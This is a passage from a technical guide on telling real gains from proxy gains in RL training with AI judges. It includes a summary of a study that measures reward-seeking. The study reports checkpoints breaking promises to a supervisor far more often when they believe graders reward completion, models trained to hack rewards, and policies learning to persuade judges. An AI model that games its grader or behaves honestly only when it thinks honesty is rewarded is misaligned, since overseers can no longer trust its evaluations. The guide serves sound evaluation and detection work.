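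A run with random rewards is a useful control, because Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. For a judge that gives graded scores, the best version of this control shuffles the scores among the responses in each group. Shuffling keeps the group's mean and standard deviation, so GRPO makes updates of the usual size, but the scores are no longer related to the responses. If the real run gains 10 points and the shuffled run gains 8, only about 2 points can be attributed to the judge's scores.

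Hidden answer keys, like those in the mathematics experiments, also help when a goal can be partly checked. A developer who trains a model to give medical advice can mix in questions with known answers, such as a diagnosis that a later biopsy confirmed. If the judge accepts more of the answers to these questions but the number of correct answers doesn't rise, the policy is learning to persuade the judge, and it is probably doing the same on the other prompts. Good results on these questions are less informative, because a policy can give the right diagnosis and still leave out the risk the patient least wants to hear about.

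Even a real gain may not justify reinforcement learning if something cheaper achieves it. Three baselines are worth running:

- Best-of-n sampling with the same judge. If the best of 16 answers from the starting model matches the trained policy, training has mainly saved the cost of sampling.
- Instructions in the prompt. Showing the policy the rubric for the very question it is answering would be unfair, because the rubric gives away much of the answer. A fair version states the general principles behind the rubrics, such as when to send someone to a doctor.
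- Supervised training on good answers. In the chat experiments with Llama, a few thousand examples from a stronger model had produced most of the gain in creative writing before reinforcement learning began.

Experts should compare the trained policy's outputs with the baselines' outputs at equal length. A baseline that relies on the training judge, as best-of-n does, can exploit that judge too.

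### Is the policy aiming at the grader?

A policy may behave well because it has learned what users need, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good answers, both policies produce the same outputs and get the same scores. Their outputs can differ when the grader is wrong or absent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, introduces a test to distinguish the two. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour.

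Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because capable models recognise the setup as a test. Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs by training instead:

1. They write two sets of realistic documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward a certain programming style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
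2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning graders, and count how often each copy uses the style.

The measure, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it and users don't − rate when users like it and the grader doesn't

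If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Two copies are necessary because documents about a style may make a model use it more, regardless of who is supposed to like it. That effect is the same in both copies, so subtracting one rate from the other removes it.

The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. They also tested honesty, with a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

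| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke it, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks very honest if one tests it only when it believes that graders reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose aims they knew. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had learned reward hacking less strongly, and its gap grew much less. When the researchers trained models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, the measure identified the right party on short programming tasks.

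The evidence for growth during training comes from one run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The document training also changes the model in other ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made it break promises much less often, so only the gap between the copies is meaningful. The measure doesn't replace the rest of the test, because a policy can exploit a judge through a narrow habit, such as adding a disclaimer, without representing the judge, and its grader gap would then be close to zero.

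### How many comparisons and how many runs

Suppose experts compare answers from two checkpoints, and the developer wants to tell a true win rate p from an even 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of independent comparisons is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55, the top is (0.98 + 0.42)², or about 1.96, and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives about 780.

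| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Showing that a later checkpoint has not got worse also takes about 780 comparisons, if the two checkpoints are equally good and the aim is to rule out a win rate below 45%. A study with 100 comparisons would detect a true fall to 45% only about 17% of the time, so a finding of "no significant decline" would be very weak evidence that the checkpoint had not got worse.

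Rater mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If raters pick the better answer only 80% of the time, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, which nearly triples the number. Comparisons on the same prompt also tend to come out the same way, so each one adds less information. With four comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the developer needs 1.9 times as many in total, or about 1,490. Having five experts judge the same pair of answers makes that one verdict more reliable, but it doesn't provide five independent comparisons. At ten minutes each, 780 comparisons for a single pair of checkpoints take 130 hours of expert time. A practical plan is to use a model as judge throughout the run and have experts compare only the starting model, the apparent peak and the final model.

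Testing a training method requires repeated runs, because comparing two checkpoints, however many times, measures only those checkpoints. In the rubric-dropout experiments, two runs with the same setup ended three points apart. If the true win rates of such runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, a single run with 780 comparisons estimates the method's average win rate with a standard error of 4.4 points. Ten times as many comparisons reduce this only to 4.0, while dividing the original 780 among five runs reduces it to 2.5. Even then, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way, because five runs only roughly show how much runs vary.

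Detecting rare collapses takes still more runs. If a method fails in a share x of runs, the chance that k runs all succeed is (1 − x)^k. At the 95% level, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and ruling out a failure rate above 10% takes 29 successful runs in a row. Few developers can afford that many runs with a large model, but they can do them with a small model and then check a few large runs for the same early signs of collapse.

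### Reading the results

No single curve can show whether the gains are real, so a developer has to read the results together. The proxy reward rises throughout in every row of this table.

| Reference score | Other results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises and holds | Experts and hidden keys agree, in every run | Real improvement over the length tested |
| Rises, then falls | Experts also prefer the earlier checkpoint | Overoptimisation, so use a checkpoint near the peak |
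| Rises, then falls | Experts see no decline at equal length | The reference judge may be penalising length |
| Rises and holds | Accuracy on hidden keys is flat or falling | The policy is persuading both judges |
| Flat | Experts prefer the later checkpoint | The reference judge can't tell good answers from better ones |
| Flat | Experts see no difference | The gain exists only in the training judge's scores |
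| Rises and holds | Shuffled rewards do as well | The reward's content isn't causing the gain |
| Rises and holds | Best-of-n or a better prompt does as well | A real gain that didn't require training |
| Rises and holds | Scores on other tasks fall | A trade-off, which may or may not be worthwhile |
| Rises and holds | The grader gap widens | Good behaviour may depend on what the model thinks is rewarded |
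| Holds in some runs, collapses in others | The settings were identical | The method is unreliable, and the failure rate matters more than the average |
| Rises and holds | The test also misses a planted bias | No conclusion until the test improves |
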